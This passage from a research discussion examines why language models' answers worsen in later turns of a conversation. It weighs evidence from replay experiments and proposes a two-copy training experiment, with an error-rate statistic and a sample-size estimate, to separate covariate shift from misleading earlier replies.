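Graf and colleagues provide contrary evidence, since their synthetic preference data improved Olmo 3's answers in late turns without any on-policy conversations. They also replaced the GPT-4 replies in the test histories with replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model. Scores fell only from 44.2 to 42.7 for the model with the extra training and from 35.0 to 33.0 for the model without it. If unfamiliar or mediocre histories were very harmful, the drops would probably have been larger.

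The test was mild, however. Each user message contained a complete request on a related topic, so a poor answer to one could do little harm to the next. In this respect the conversations resemble the translation task, where splitting caused no loss. More important, GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes differ from those Olmo 3 would make, so even the weaker histories can't be used to test whether a model recovers from its own mistakes.

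Practice with long conversations explains only part of the improvement. Graf and colleagues cut each of their 10,000 additional conversations to a single exchange and trained on those. The score rose from 35.0 to 38.9, compared with 40.9 for the full conversations. About two-thirds of the gain from the full conversations therefore came from more chat data of any kind.

### Other explanations of decline

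A score that falls over turns has at least five possible explanations. They differ in how replacing the model's own replies with equally long ones from another assistant should affect the score.

| Explanation | Why later replies get worse | With another assistant's replies in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | There is more text to search | Same decline |
| Missing information | The model must combine facts from several messages, or guess them | Same decline |
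| Scarce multi-turn data | The model has had little practice with late turns | Same decline |
| Misleading replies | Early guesses mislead any reader | Less decline if the other assistant guesses less |
| Covariate shift | The model's mistakes lead to histories it never trained on | Less decline if the replies resemble the training data |

The experiments with split tasks weaken some of these explanations. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because the conversations are mostly short, and replacing the model's answers with neutral filler of the same length did no more harm than replacing them with a single word. However, meaningless filler may be easier to ignore than a long, plausible answer. Missing information clearly matters, but GPT-4o still fell short after the user had restated everything.

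Misleading replies and covariate shift are the hardest causes to tell apart, because removing the model's own replies should help in either case. A wrong answer in the transcript might mislead a model even if it had trained on thousands of similar transcripts. The replay experiments vary what a finished model reads, but separating these two causes also requires varying what it trained on.

### A comparison that would separate them

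An experiment could isolate the effect of who wrote the assistant's earlier turns by training two copies of the same model, each on a different set of conversations. In one set the data-collecting policy wrote those turns, and in the other the model itself did. The sets should otherwise match, including in their opening messages, user, lengths, number of examples at each turn, and the source and scoring of the replies that training compares. After training, the experiment would test both copies on new histories of both kinds.

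Let $e_h(A,B)$ be the error rate at turn $h$ of the copy trained on histories of kind $A$ when it continues histories of kind $B$. The quantity of interest is

$$D_h=\big[e_h(\text{rec},\text{own})-e_h(\text{rec},\text{rec})\big]-\big[e_h(\text{own},\text{own})-e_h(\text{own},\text{rec})\big]$$

where "rec" stands for recorded histories and "own" for the model's own. Suppose the copy trained on recorded histories errs in 7% of recorded histories and 18% of the model's own, while the other copy errs in 8% and 12%. Then $D_h = 11-4=7$ percentage points. If the model's own histories are longer, vaguer or more misleading, they are harder for both copies, and this common difficulty cancels. What remains is the advantage each copy has on the kind of history it trained on. Covariate shift predicts zero at the first turn, a positive value afterwards, and probably growth from turn to turn. If one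 of the other four explanations were the whole story, $D_h$ would stay near zero throughout.

Testing whether errors compound would then require each copy to hold complete conversations with a user who reacts to what it says. Studies that replay recorded user messages, including those by Li and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, all omit this step.

The experiment would have to be large. With 500 histories for each of the four error rates in the example, the standard error of $D_h$ is about 2.8 points, so an effect of 7 points would be about 2.5 standard errors. The average benefit of on-policy histories in the REFUEL experiments is closer to 2 points, and detecting an effect of that size equally clearly would take about 6,000 histories for each rate.
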